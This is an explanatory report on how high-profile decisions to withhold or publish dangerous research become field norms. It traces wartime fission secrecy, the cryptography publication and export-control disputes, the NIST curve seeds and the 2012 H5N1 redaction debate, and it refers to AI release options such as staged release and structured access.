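# How one high-profile release decision becomes a research field's norm

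## What is a release norm, and how can we tell that one was copied?

A release decision is a choice about who may see or use a research result, in what form and when. Most are routine, as when a journal prints a paper that anyone may read. Occasionally a result looks dangerous enough that its authors, an editor or a government considers withholding part of it, and the whole field hears what they decided. If other researchers with similar results then feel they must do the same, or explain why they did not, the field has a release norm. Disputes over withholding results arose in cryptography in the 1970s, in influenza research in 2011 and in artificial intelligence (AI) in 2019. In this report, a template is an earlier decision whose form others reuse.

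A field can copy the form of a decision without its rationale, meaning the reasons people gave when they made it. Drift happens when the field keeps withholding or publishing a certain kind of result after the original reasons have lapsed, after others have replaced them, or without anyone checking whether they still apply.

### Between full publication and secrecy

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) sorts the ways of releasing research by content (what is released), timing (when) and distribution (to whom).

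Redaction changes a paper's content, because the authors remove chosen details before publishing it. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended this for two papers on H5N1 bird flu that *Science* and *Nature* were considering. The board had no legal authority over either journal, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, and authors and editors usually make the final decision on a paper. In AI, the content is often the model itself. A developer that chooses open weights publishes the model's trained numerical parameters so that anyone can download and run it, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023.

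Delay postpones publication without changing the content. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) reported work on plutonium. The *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, had received it in January 1941, and printed it with a note giving that date and the words "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". In such cases the authors ask for the delay and the editor agrees. In a staged release, developers release several versions of a system, from less to more capable, with time between them to study the effects. The AI company OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019 because it feared the full version would be misused.

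The remaining options restrict distribution. Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled service without getting a copy, which is how OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had already suggested "central access licensing models", along with a risk assessment before publication. Trusted access is narrower because the developer gives the model, or its less restricted version, only to users it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The developer of an AI model usually decides alone, since at the start nobody else has a copy. Complete secrecy, the most restrictive option, is hard to maintain without a government's support.

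### Why publication is the default

Scientists are expected to publish in full unless they can justify doing otherwise. *The Normative Structure of Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), traces this expectation to four norms that scientists treat as binding. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Disinterestedness makes them answerable to fellow experts who can check their results, and organized skepticism requires them to suspend judgment until the evidence is in. The fourth norm, which Merton called "communism" in the sense of common ownership, bears most directly on release. It holds that discoveries grow out of collaboration and belong to the community, while the discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem.

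Recognition depends on publication, so scientists have both ambition and duty as reasons to publish. Merton's example of someone who resisted both was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English chemist who left important discoveries unpublished. Later writers admired his talent but thought him selfish. Asking a scientist to withhold a result therefore means asking them to sacrifice both principle and credit.

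Merton inferred these norms, which nobody had written down as a code, from scientists' conduct, their writing about the scientific spirit, and their indignation when a colleague violated the norms. That indignation distinguishes a norm from a habit, which is only what people usually do and can drop without explanation. A law has a text and a penalty, and it binds even those who think it foolish. AI research around 2019 had both norms and habits. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that planned to charge for access, as a sign of a strong norm of openness. They also observe that few laboratories always published a full working system with their papers, often for practical or commercial reasons. Leaving out parts of the system was closer to a habit, although it may already have conflicted with a norm, since conferences had begun to demand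 code and data.

### Signs of copying, signs of drift

Four signs suggest that a later decision copied an earlier one: the people who made it cite the earlier one, it takes the same form, it follows soon after, and nothing else happening at the time would have been enough to produce it. Any one of these signs can mislead on its own.

Citation is the easiest evidence of copying to find and probably the weakest, because people may invoke a famous precedent while doing something quite different. During the bird flu dispute of 2012, people compared it with the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, rejected the parallel in a radio report carried by WUTC (2012). Her meeting had dealt with hypothetical experiments that nobody had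 done, whereas the flu viruses already existed and much of the new argument was about who could read the details.

The last sign is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Letters, minutes and interviews help because they can show what the decision-makers were thinking.

Drift needs a separate test. A faithful copy and an empty one can look the same from outside, so the comparison has to be between reasons, and four questions bring those out:

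- What harm did people fear?
- How soon could others reproduce the result?
- Who kept access?
- What would end the restriction?

The answers given for the original decision are the baseline. The norm has drifted if those answers have since changed but the restriction has not, or if the people who maintain the restriction can no longer give any. The same test applies to a norm of openness, except that the questions ask why people once judged the harm small or the secrecy useless.

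### Uranium fission, 1939 to 1946

An early case illustrates both tests. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed it from private papers and interviews.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in the 1930s, before anyone knew how to start one. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to make the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues thought the physics wouldn't work, found the secrecy strange and suspected he was after money.

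In January 1939 news reached New York that chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. Szilard, who had moved to New York, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

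On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris. He warned that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. By then Fermi had reluctantly accepted the view of a majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers.

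The proper request reached Paris only at the end of March, in a telegram from Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf. Under the plan, physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to fix the date of discovery, but the journals would delay printing them until no harm was likely. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that a bomb could be built or kept secret.

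Joliot cabled back that he preferred to publish. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he did not expect everyone to honour a pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. If a rival published first, he might also lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power, which seemed to him much nearer than a bomb. He was sure that privately circulated papers would reach Germany anyway. An inaccurate American press release had also led his team to believe that the main facts were already out.

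The physicist Henry Smyth explained Joliot's refusal more simply in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account. He attributed it to a single letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. He also counted Fermi among those pressing for restriction. Weart had the telegrams and the recollections of Joliot's colleagues, so his version is better supported on both points.

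Columbia then released its papers. Joliot's next article, in April, prompted physicists in Britain, Germany and possibly the Soviet Union to alert their governments.

#### The plan returns

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. The war is enough to explain why they stopped, although the form and timing also fit a copied norm. The German physicists were also the people Szilard had wanted to keep fission research from.

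In the United States, by contrast, Szilard held back a paper of his own in February 1940 and persuaded several colleagues to do the same. He had also suggested to the government's uranium committee that physicists without a reputation be compensated, perhaps with extra salary, for the credit they would lose by not publishing. The committee did nothing. An admiral who sat in on its April meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

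Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a scheme in which editors would send doubtful papers to a committee of the National Research Council. Breit's subcommittee would judge those on uranium. Sensitive papers would go to a limited number of researchers and appear in print later with their original dates. This was the scheme in Weisskopf's telegram, sent little more than a year earlier, with a review panel added. There is also a personal link, since Weart's interview notes, *Gregory Breit* (1975), record that Breit had talked at length with Szilard and Szilard's ally Eugene Wigner before making the proposal.

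The war clearly explains why others agreed to Breit's proposal. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Whether the war is also enough to explain the proposal itself depends partly on when Breit made it. Weart dates it to around the beginning of June 1940, as France was collapsing. Smyth dates it to a meeting in April, before Germany attacked France, which would give Szilard's persuasion a larger role. Breit may have raised the idea in April and written to the editors in June. In either case, he took the form of the proposal from Szilard.

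In mid-June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had not realised that it bore on fission, and colleagues from as far away as Britain protested. A year earlier, Fermi had taken offence at the idea of secrecy. By Merton's criterion, this change in what provoked indignation shows that withholding had become the norm for this subject. The norm soon spread well beyond fission. Within a year, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals were cooperating, in every field related to national defence, though no law required them to.

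#### From norm to statute

The voluntary system shrank as physicists moved into war work, where secrecy had official rules. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, finds that civilian scientists, not the army, first imposed the rule that each person should learn only what a task required. They wanted to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets, a reason that has little to do with Szilard's. Their committee's former secretary later judged the rigid version of the rule unnecessary.

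After the war, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Quist reports that an early draft would have left basic science free and controlled only the related technology, but legislators found it too hard to separate the two. The final text defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what a new Atomic Energy Commission cleared for publication. Breit's committee had reviewed doubtful papers one by one, whereas the Act made such information secret from the moment it came into being. The most serious violations carried the death penalty.

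The four questions show how much the reason for secrecy had changed. In 1939 the feared harm was a bomb in the hands of Nazi Germany. By 1946 Germany had lost, and the Act guarded against injury to the United States or advantage to "any foreign nation". Congress had new grounds for this, including news early that year of Soviet espionage, so the original reason had been replaced, not just forgotten. This is still drift in the sense used here, because secrecy continued after the enemy that had justified it was defeated.

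Weart finds that only Joliot's and Fermi's groups were chasing the same result in 1939, though both men believed that laboratories everywhere were. Secrecy might therefore have gained more time than its opponents supposed. After the war, however, many scientists from the bomb project insisted that Soviet physicists could work everything out for themselves and that there was "no secret to be kept", as *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts. Silence could also reveal secret work. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a bomb programme, according to the Linda Hall Library.

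Access narrowed at each step. Szilard would have given access to cooperating laboratories in four countries, while Breit's circle consisted of researchers he and his colleagues trusted without official clearance. The Act required an FBI investigation before most people could see restricted data. The Act may also have applied to private citizens. Wellerstein describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of them from the bomb project, who wrote a book from published sources and had to negotiate with the War Department over one chapter. The Act left unclear whether their own deductions counted as restricted.

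The withholding ended, as Breit had promised, and many of the papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, appeared in the *Physical Review* in April 1946 (APS News, 2024). The Act, which became law that August, set an end condition for only one restriction, its ban on exchanging information with other nations about the industrial uses of atomic energy. That ban would last until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy were in place. Other information could be released only if the Commission judged that publishing it would do no harm.

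## How did cryptographers win the freedom to publish, and which rules remained?

Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, never had an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. For most of the field's history, governments hardly needed one, because they and their armed forces kept the subject to themselves. In the United States, the work was the responsibility of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

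University researchers ended this monopoly within about a year. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over an open line. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, a practical system that built on their ideas, by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT researchers offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and received 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), whose account draws on interviews and a declassified NSA history. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but regarded their technique as classified.

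### The 1977 symposium

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical information to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The government treated cryptography with defence uses as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, so if Meyer was right, giving a talk on it could count as exporting arms.

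Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it was trying to suppress scholarship. He cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

In a memo to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, Hellman asked whether he could publish and explained why he wanted to. He granted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies in the Second World War, since they could improve their own ciphers while denying the same advances to the enemy. But businesses had not needed encryption in the 1940s. They now relied on computers, and Hellman argued that poor commercial cryptography itself threatened national security. He had also tried to avoid interfering with the NSA's work, but its staff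 would not tell him which topics to stay away from.

Schwartz concluded that publication was legal. Neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover unclassified work on codes. A prosecutor might try the arms export law, but a conviction might not survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Schwartz told Hellman that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

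Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present their own work. Schwartz advised against it, because Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills and a long case would harm a young researcher more than a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October they stood on the stage while Hellman gave their papers, and the government took no action.

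According to Wallerstein, MIT settled into a routine of sending its cryptography results to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other researchers for comment. This gave the NSA notice of new work but no power to stop it.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Inventors had less protection than authors. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a letter imposing a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The letter gave no reason for the order, no end date and no way to appeal.

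Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. The Patent Office told them the Army was responsible. They later learned from government files that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was behind the order, as Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts. They took their story to *Science*. After widespread protests, the government lifted the order on Davida's device in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler in October.

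Most secrecy orders never attracted that kind of attention. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) traces the practice to 1917 and finds that every version of it had been based on a war or the imminent prospect of one. In 1951 Congress let existing orders continue until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman had declared during the Korean War. That emergency formally lasted until the late 1970s, so the temporary measure lasted 27 years. In the last 20 of those years, between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any time. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified, and Congress had never given a reason for keeping inventions secret in peacetime.

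One case in the committee's files is a clear example of drift. In 1963 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles used in a military aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order remained until February 1975.

### Voluntary review

Inman had become NSA director on the day Meyer wrote his letter. The academics puzzled him, since he recalled that only governments and drug dealers were buying encryption at the time. He went to California to ask researchers and company leaders what they were doing, and learned that they expected commercial computers to need protection that the government would not supply. He still worried that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the NSA could not break.

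An internal panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary compliance. He tried the law first, using the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as his template. According to the NSA's own history, the bill was "dead on arrival". Legislators in 1946 had been dealing with a weapon that had already destroyed two cities, but Congress now wanted to free American trade from the Pentagon's restrictions, and the Carter administration was anxious to protect academic freedom.

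The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered and rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because none of them had sought a security clearance, so they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

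Under the plan the group proposed in 1981, authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain any proposed cuts or delays as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could still ignore the result.

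This resembles the scheme that Gregory Breit organised for uranium papers in 1940. One large difference is that Breit's reviewers were fellow scientists, while these worked for the agency that wanted the secrecy. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since Wallerstein attributes the design to the group's wish to satisfy the NSA without compulsion and mentions no wartime model.

Davida, the only member who had been under a secrecy order, wrote a dissent opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, the same difficulty that had led Congress to control basic nuclear science. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the government would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

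By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found national security problems in two, and Wallerstein reports that all parties were satisfied with the resolution. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so researchers seem to have used the scheme often. The small number of objections could mean that the danger was rare, or that researchers with the most sensitive results did not submit them.

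#### What the NSA feared

The government had a stronger case than Meyer's letter suggested. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or learn from published work that their existing ciphers were weak. Publication might also expose American codes and shorten the life of equipment that stayed in use for decades and could not be quickly replaced. In 1982 some of that equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems meant to last until 2030.

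The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might be published before anyone at the agency had read it. Submitting papers for security review and publication at the same time made this more likely.

Wallerstein recognised that too much secrecy could itself damage national security, because businesses needed strong encryption to stop foreign agents from tampering with financial data. Hellman had made a similar argument in 1977, and now it appeared in an official study.

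The NSA also tried to influence research funding. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing results from projects proposed by Adleman and Rivest would probably harm national security, and suggested that both men contact the NSA about funding. The NSF itself funded Adleman, but required him to let it review any potentially classifiable results before publication and to wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different wording for Rivest's grant.

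Voluntary review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied. He said the damage had been smaller than he had feared, because few buyers outside governments wanted strong encryption and it spread slowly. Asked whether he would make the same choices again, he said he would now want strong systems available quickly to protect companies' information. Events largely proved Hellman right, but he regretted how he had made his decision. He said that in the heat of the dispute he had followed his ego and stopped asking what was right. He realised this only after watching a documentary about the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

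### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By 1982 the argument had spread well beyond cryptography. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities, and the Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences. Its panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that open scientific communication had contributed little.

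The Corson report recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met a full set of conditions. The technology had to be developing rapidly, have direct military uses and offer the Soviet Union a significant benefit soon. The United States also had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries with equally good controls. Anyone applying these conditions would have to consider the harm and how soon others could get the same knowledge. The secrecy orders of the time did not require anyone to explain either.

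Voluntary review did not become the general model. In his case study for the panel, Wallerstein warned that cryptography was an unusual field, with only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and one government agency that understood their papers because it used the same techniques. Officials would find it much harder to judge papers in most other sciences.

President Reagan adopted the report's preference for openness in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), dated 21 September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".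 If national security requires control, the government must classify the work, and each agency should decide whether to do so before it awards a grant.

This made restriction an official act for which a particular agency was responsible. A funding agency could not pressure a scientist to withhold unclassified results and call that policy. The *Physics Today* editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the change as a milestone for which scientists had fought hard. In *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a critic in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* saw a loophole in the wording.

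The directive applied "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The Arms Export Control Act was such a statute, so the directive did not remove Meyer's threat to cryptographers.

### What export law counts as published

Export law has its own way of protecting open science, and it works differently from NSDD-189. An American researcher with unclassified technical information can work through it in three steps:

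1. Is anyone exporting it? The definition is broad. Telling a foreign national about the information, or letting them look at it, can count as an export even inside the United States.
2. Is it published? The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers for civilian goods with military uses, generally exclude information that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. They also exclude the results of fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. If either exclusion applies, the researcher needs no licence.
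3. If it is not published, is it on the control list? If so, the researcher may need a licence, depending on the country it is going to and on whether an exception applies.

The second step depends on how many people can get the information, regardless of how dangerous it is. This makes some sense, because a foreign government can read any paper that is open to everyone, so requiring a licence would not keep the information from it. Licensing publication itself would also raise First Amendment problems.

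The law, however, makes full publication the easiest course and puts the greatest legal burden on partial sharing, which a cautious scientist might prefer. Suppose a scientist publishes a paper without its riskiest details and sends those details to fifty trusted colleagues, some of them abroad. The published paper is exempt, but the details remain unpublished, so if they are on the control list the scientist may need licences to send them overseas. Posting everything online would require no licence. This problem returned with the influenza papers of 2012.

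### PGP, Karn and Bernstein

These exclusions did not apply to encryption software. Until 1996 most of it came under the State Department's munitions rules, although the Commerce Department also listed cryptography, as the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes. The State Department treated an encryption program as a weapon rather than as information about one, so its rules applied even if the public could already read the code.

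In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and the government opened a criminal investigation into him. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's entire source code, the text that programmers write, as a book. A reader could scan the pages and turn them back into working software. The government closed the investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a later version and turned them back into working software.

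In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in it. Officials told him he could export the book freely but would need a licence for a disk with the same code. A federal judge in Washington rejected his challenge to this decision in 1996.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the government controlled the export of encryption but not of hash functions, which reduce a message of any length to a short fixed-length value. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show that the rule was absurd, because anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption system. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department replied that he needed a licence for the code, for a set of instructions in English and even for his academic paper. The department dropped the requirement for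 the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

In late 1996, while his case was in progress, President Clinton moved regulation of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but the new rules denied encryption software the usual exclusion for published material. Source code needed a licence on a disk or a public website but not on paper. Officials also reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, perhaps with the PGP book in mind.

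In August 1997 District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel found the new rules unconstitutional. She barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She then suspended her order while the government appealed.

On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed with her by two votes to one. Its opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) explains that cryptographers write source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians write equations, and that colleagues test those ideas by running the code. The majority therefore treated source code as speech. This made requiring a licence before publication a prior restraint, a form of advance censorship that American courts almost never allow.

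The licensing system also lacked safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard to follow. They had ninety days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring the case to the president. An applicant could not ask a court to review the final decision.

The government replied that it had no interest in Bernstein's ideas. Code can operate a computer, and the NSA wanted officials to control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does". A State Department official said that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their communications from American intelligence. The dissenting judge accepted that source code can be expressive, but thought that exchanging it was conduct, and that it wasn't expressive often enough for Bernstein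 to challenge the whole system.

The majority answered that speech does not lose its protection because it has a little functionality. Its position was easier to defend because the government never argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything on its own because Bernstein had left out the hash function. The judges limited their ruling to source code and expressed no view on object code, the form that a computer runs.

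The arguments on both sides had changed since 1977. Hellman had defended publication mainly because businesses needed encryption. Bernstein won on the right to free speech, which would have applied even if nobody had needed Snuffle. Banisar's *Stopping Science* reports that the Justice Department and the FBI had joined the NSA and taken the lead in calling for limits on encryption inside the United States. A policy meant to preserve foreign intelligence was now also meant to help domestic policing.

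#### A victory without a final ruling

The government asked for a rehearing, and on 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit (1999) agreed to have a larger panel of judges rehear the case. This withdrew the May opinion, so it no longer bound anyone. The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department exempted publicly available encryption source code from licensing, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

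Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who had held back his own work for fear of breaking the rules, won the ruling that lasted. In April 2000, another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down any of the new rules, but sent the case back to the lower court to consider them.

Cryptographers gained the freedom to publish code through a regulation that officials could in principle amend, though Junger's precedent supported that freedom. The lawsuits probably hastened the change, but software companies had also pressed for years to sell strong encryption abroad, and their pressure alone might have produced it. Bernstein amended his complaint in January 2002 to argue that the revised rules were still a prior restraint.

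Companies still had to follow export rules for many encryption products, and researchers had to follow them for controlled technology they had not published. The Patent Office could still issue secrecy orders.

### The duty to notify

Under the exemption of 2000, anyone who put encryption source code online had to email the government its internet address or send a copy. They did not need to wait for an answer, and officials could not refuse. MIT had voluntarily adopted the same arrangement two decades earlier, although there is no evidence that the Commerce Department got the idea from MIT.

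By 2021 the notices went to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security and to a coordinator at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. That March, the bureau's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) ended the notice requirement for most code, keeping it only for "non-standard cryptography". The law firm Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* explains that this generally means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. The bureau expected the change to reduce the number of notices by 80 percent.

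| How someone releases encryption source code | Early 1997 | From January 2000 | From March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In print | No licence, though officials could restrict easily scanned pages | No licence | No licence |
| Online, for everyone | Licence | No licence, but notice to the government | No licence; notice only for non-standard cryptography |
| Privately, to chosen people abroad | Licence | Licence, or an exception with its own conditions | Licence, or an exception with its own conditions |

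Most of the notices seem to have achieved little, and the reason for requiring them had disappeared for much of the two decades. The original fear was that foreign governments and criminals would use encryption that the NSA could not break, and an email announcing that such encryption was already online could not prevent that. At best, it gave the agency a list of places to look. Such a list may have been useful in 2000, but if the bureau's estimate is right, about four in five notices concerned standard methods that the NSA already knew. The bureau said the change would reduce paperwork while still meeting national security goals, which comes close to conceding that those notices had not served those goals.

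The remaining fifth of the notices make more sense, because a cipher outside the recognised standards may be new to the NSA's analysts and they can learn something from a notice about it. These notices also slightly ease the agency's old worry about a breakthrough that nobody there had seen. Narrowing the rule brought it closer to its original purpose than it had been since 2000. A similar boundary between published and restricted material later became important for export controls on AI models.

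### The unexplained seeds

The NSA could no longer expect to control publication, but it still had influence over technical standards. In the 1970s it had tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher widely used by banks, from 64 bits to 48. A shorter key makes a cipher easier to break. They compromised on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly called the accusation that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs considers that statement misleading at best, given the declassified record.

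That history made people suspicious of a later standard. In 2000 the government adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to create and check digital signatures. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes how each curve came from a seed, a starting number that the NSA supplied without explanation. The designers ran each seed through a hash function, so they could not directly choose the curve they wanted. But someone might have searched through enormous numbers of seeds for one that produced a curve with a secret weakness.

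Specialists mostly thought this implausible, and by the time anyone pressed the question, the NSA's own people could not remember how they had made the seeds. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the solution, reproduced the result. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) calculates that even on generous assumptions the NSA could have chosen from only about a billion options, far too few for the kind of search that critics had described.

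A sentence of explanation in 2000 might have prevented a quarter-century of speculation, which Valsorda believes damaged confidence in sound systems. Daniel Bernstein, one of the two researchers who had worked out how such a search might succeed, had by then designed a competing curve. Valsorda now recommends the government's curves over Bernstein's, although new signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are about to replace them.

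## Why were the 2012 H5N1 papers first held back and then published in full?

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that scientists first identified in people in Asia in 1997. By early 2012 it had killed 59 percent of the people with confirmed infections, though that figure leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor. The virus rarely passed from birds to people and almost never from one person to another. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals.

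In 2011 two research teams working on H5N1 produced modified viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team, which sent its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other, which sent its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

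### The advice to redact

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the experiment "stupid" and the outcome "very bad news", according to Murdock and Koepsell's *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014). Reporters soon learned that he planned to publish the details.

According to Ehrlich's *H5N1* (2014), the White House's national security staff saw both manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, writes that the two journals asked for the review. Ehrlich was closer to events, as a member of the board, and the board's own reports also describe the request as coming from the government.

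The government had set up the board after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Its members held security clearances, which most scientists do not. In 2005 they had already reviewed two papers on reconstructing the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic and favoured open publication, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

This time the board unanimously recommended redaction. It classed both papers as dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, said the journals should print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It called the recommendations "non-binding" and promised a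 secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

The board's members defended the advice in *Science* in January, in an article that the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. They thought the main finding should be public so that governments could prepare for a pandemic virus that might arise naturally. They thought the details should be withheld because they could help a person, organisation or government build such a virus on purpose. The members admitted that the risk was hard to assess, as it depended on the intentions and skills of unknown people, but they judged the possible harm unusually large and greater than the benefit of full publication. They knew that their advice was the first of its kind in the life sciences and might set a precedent.

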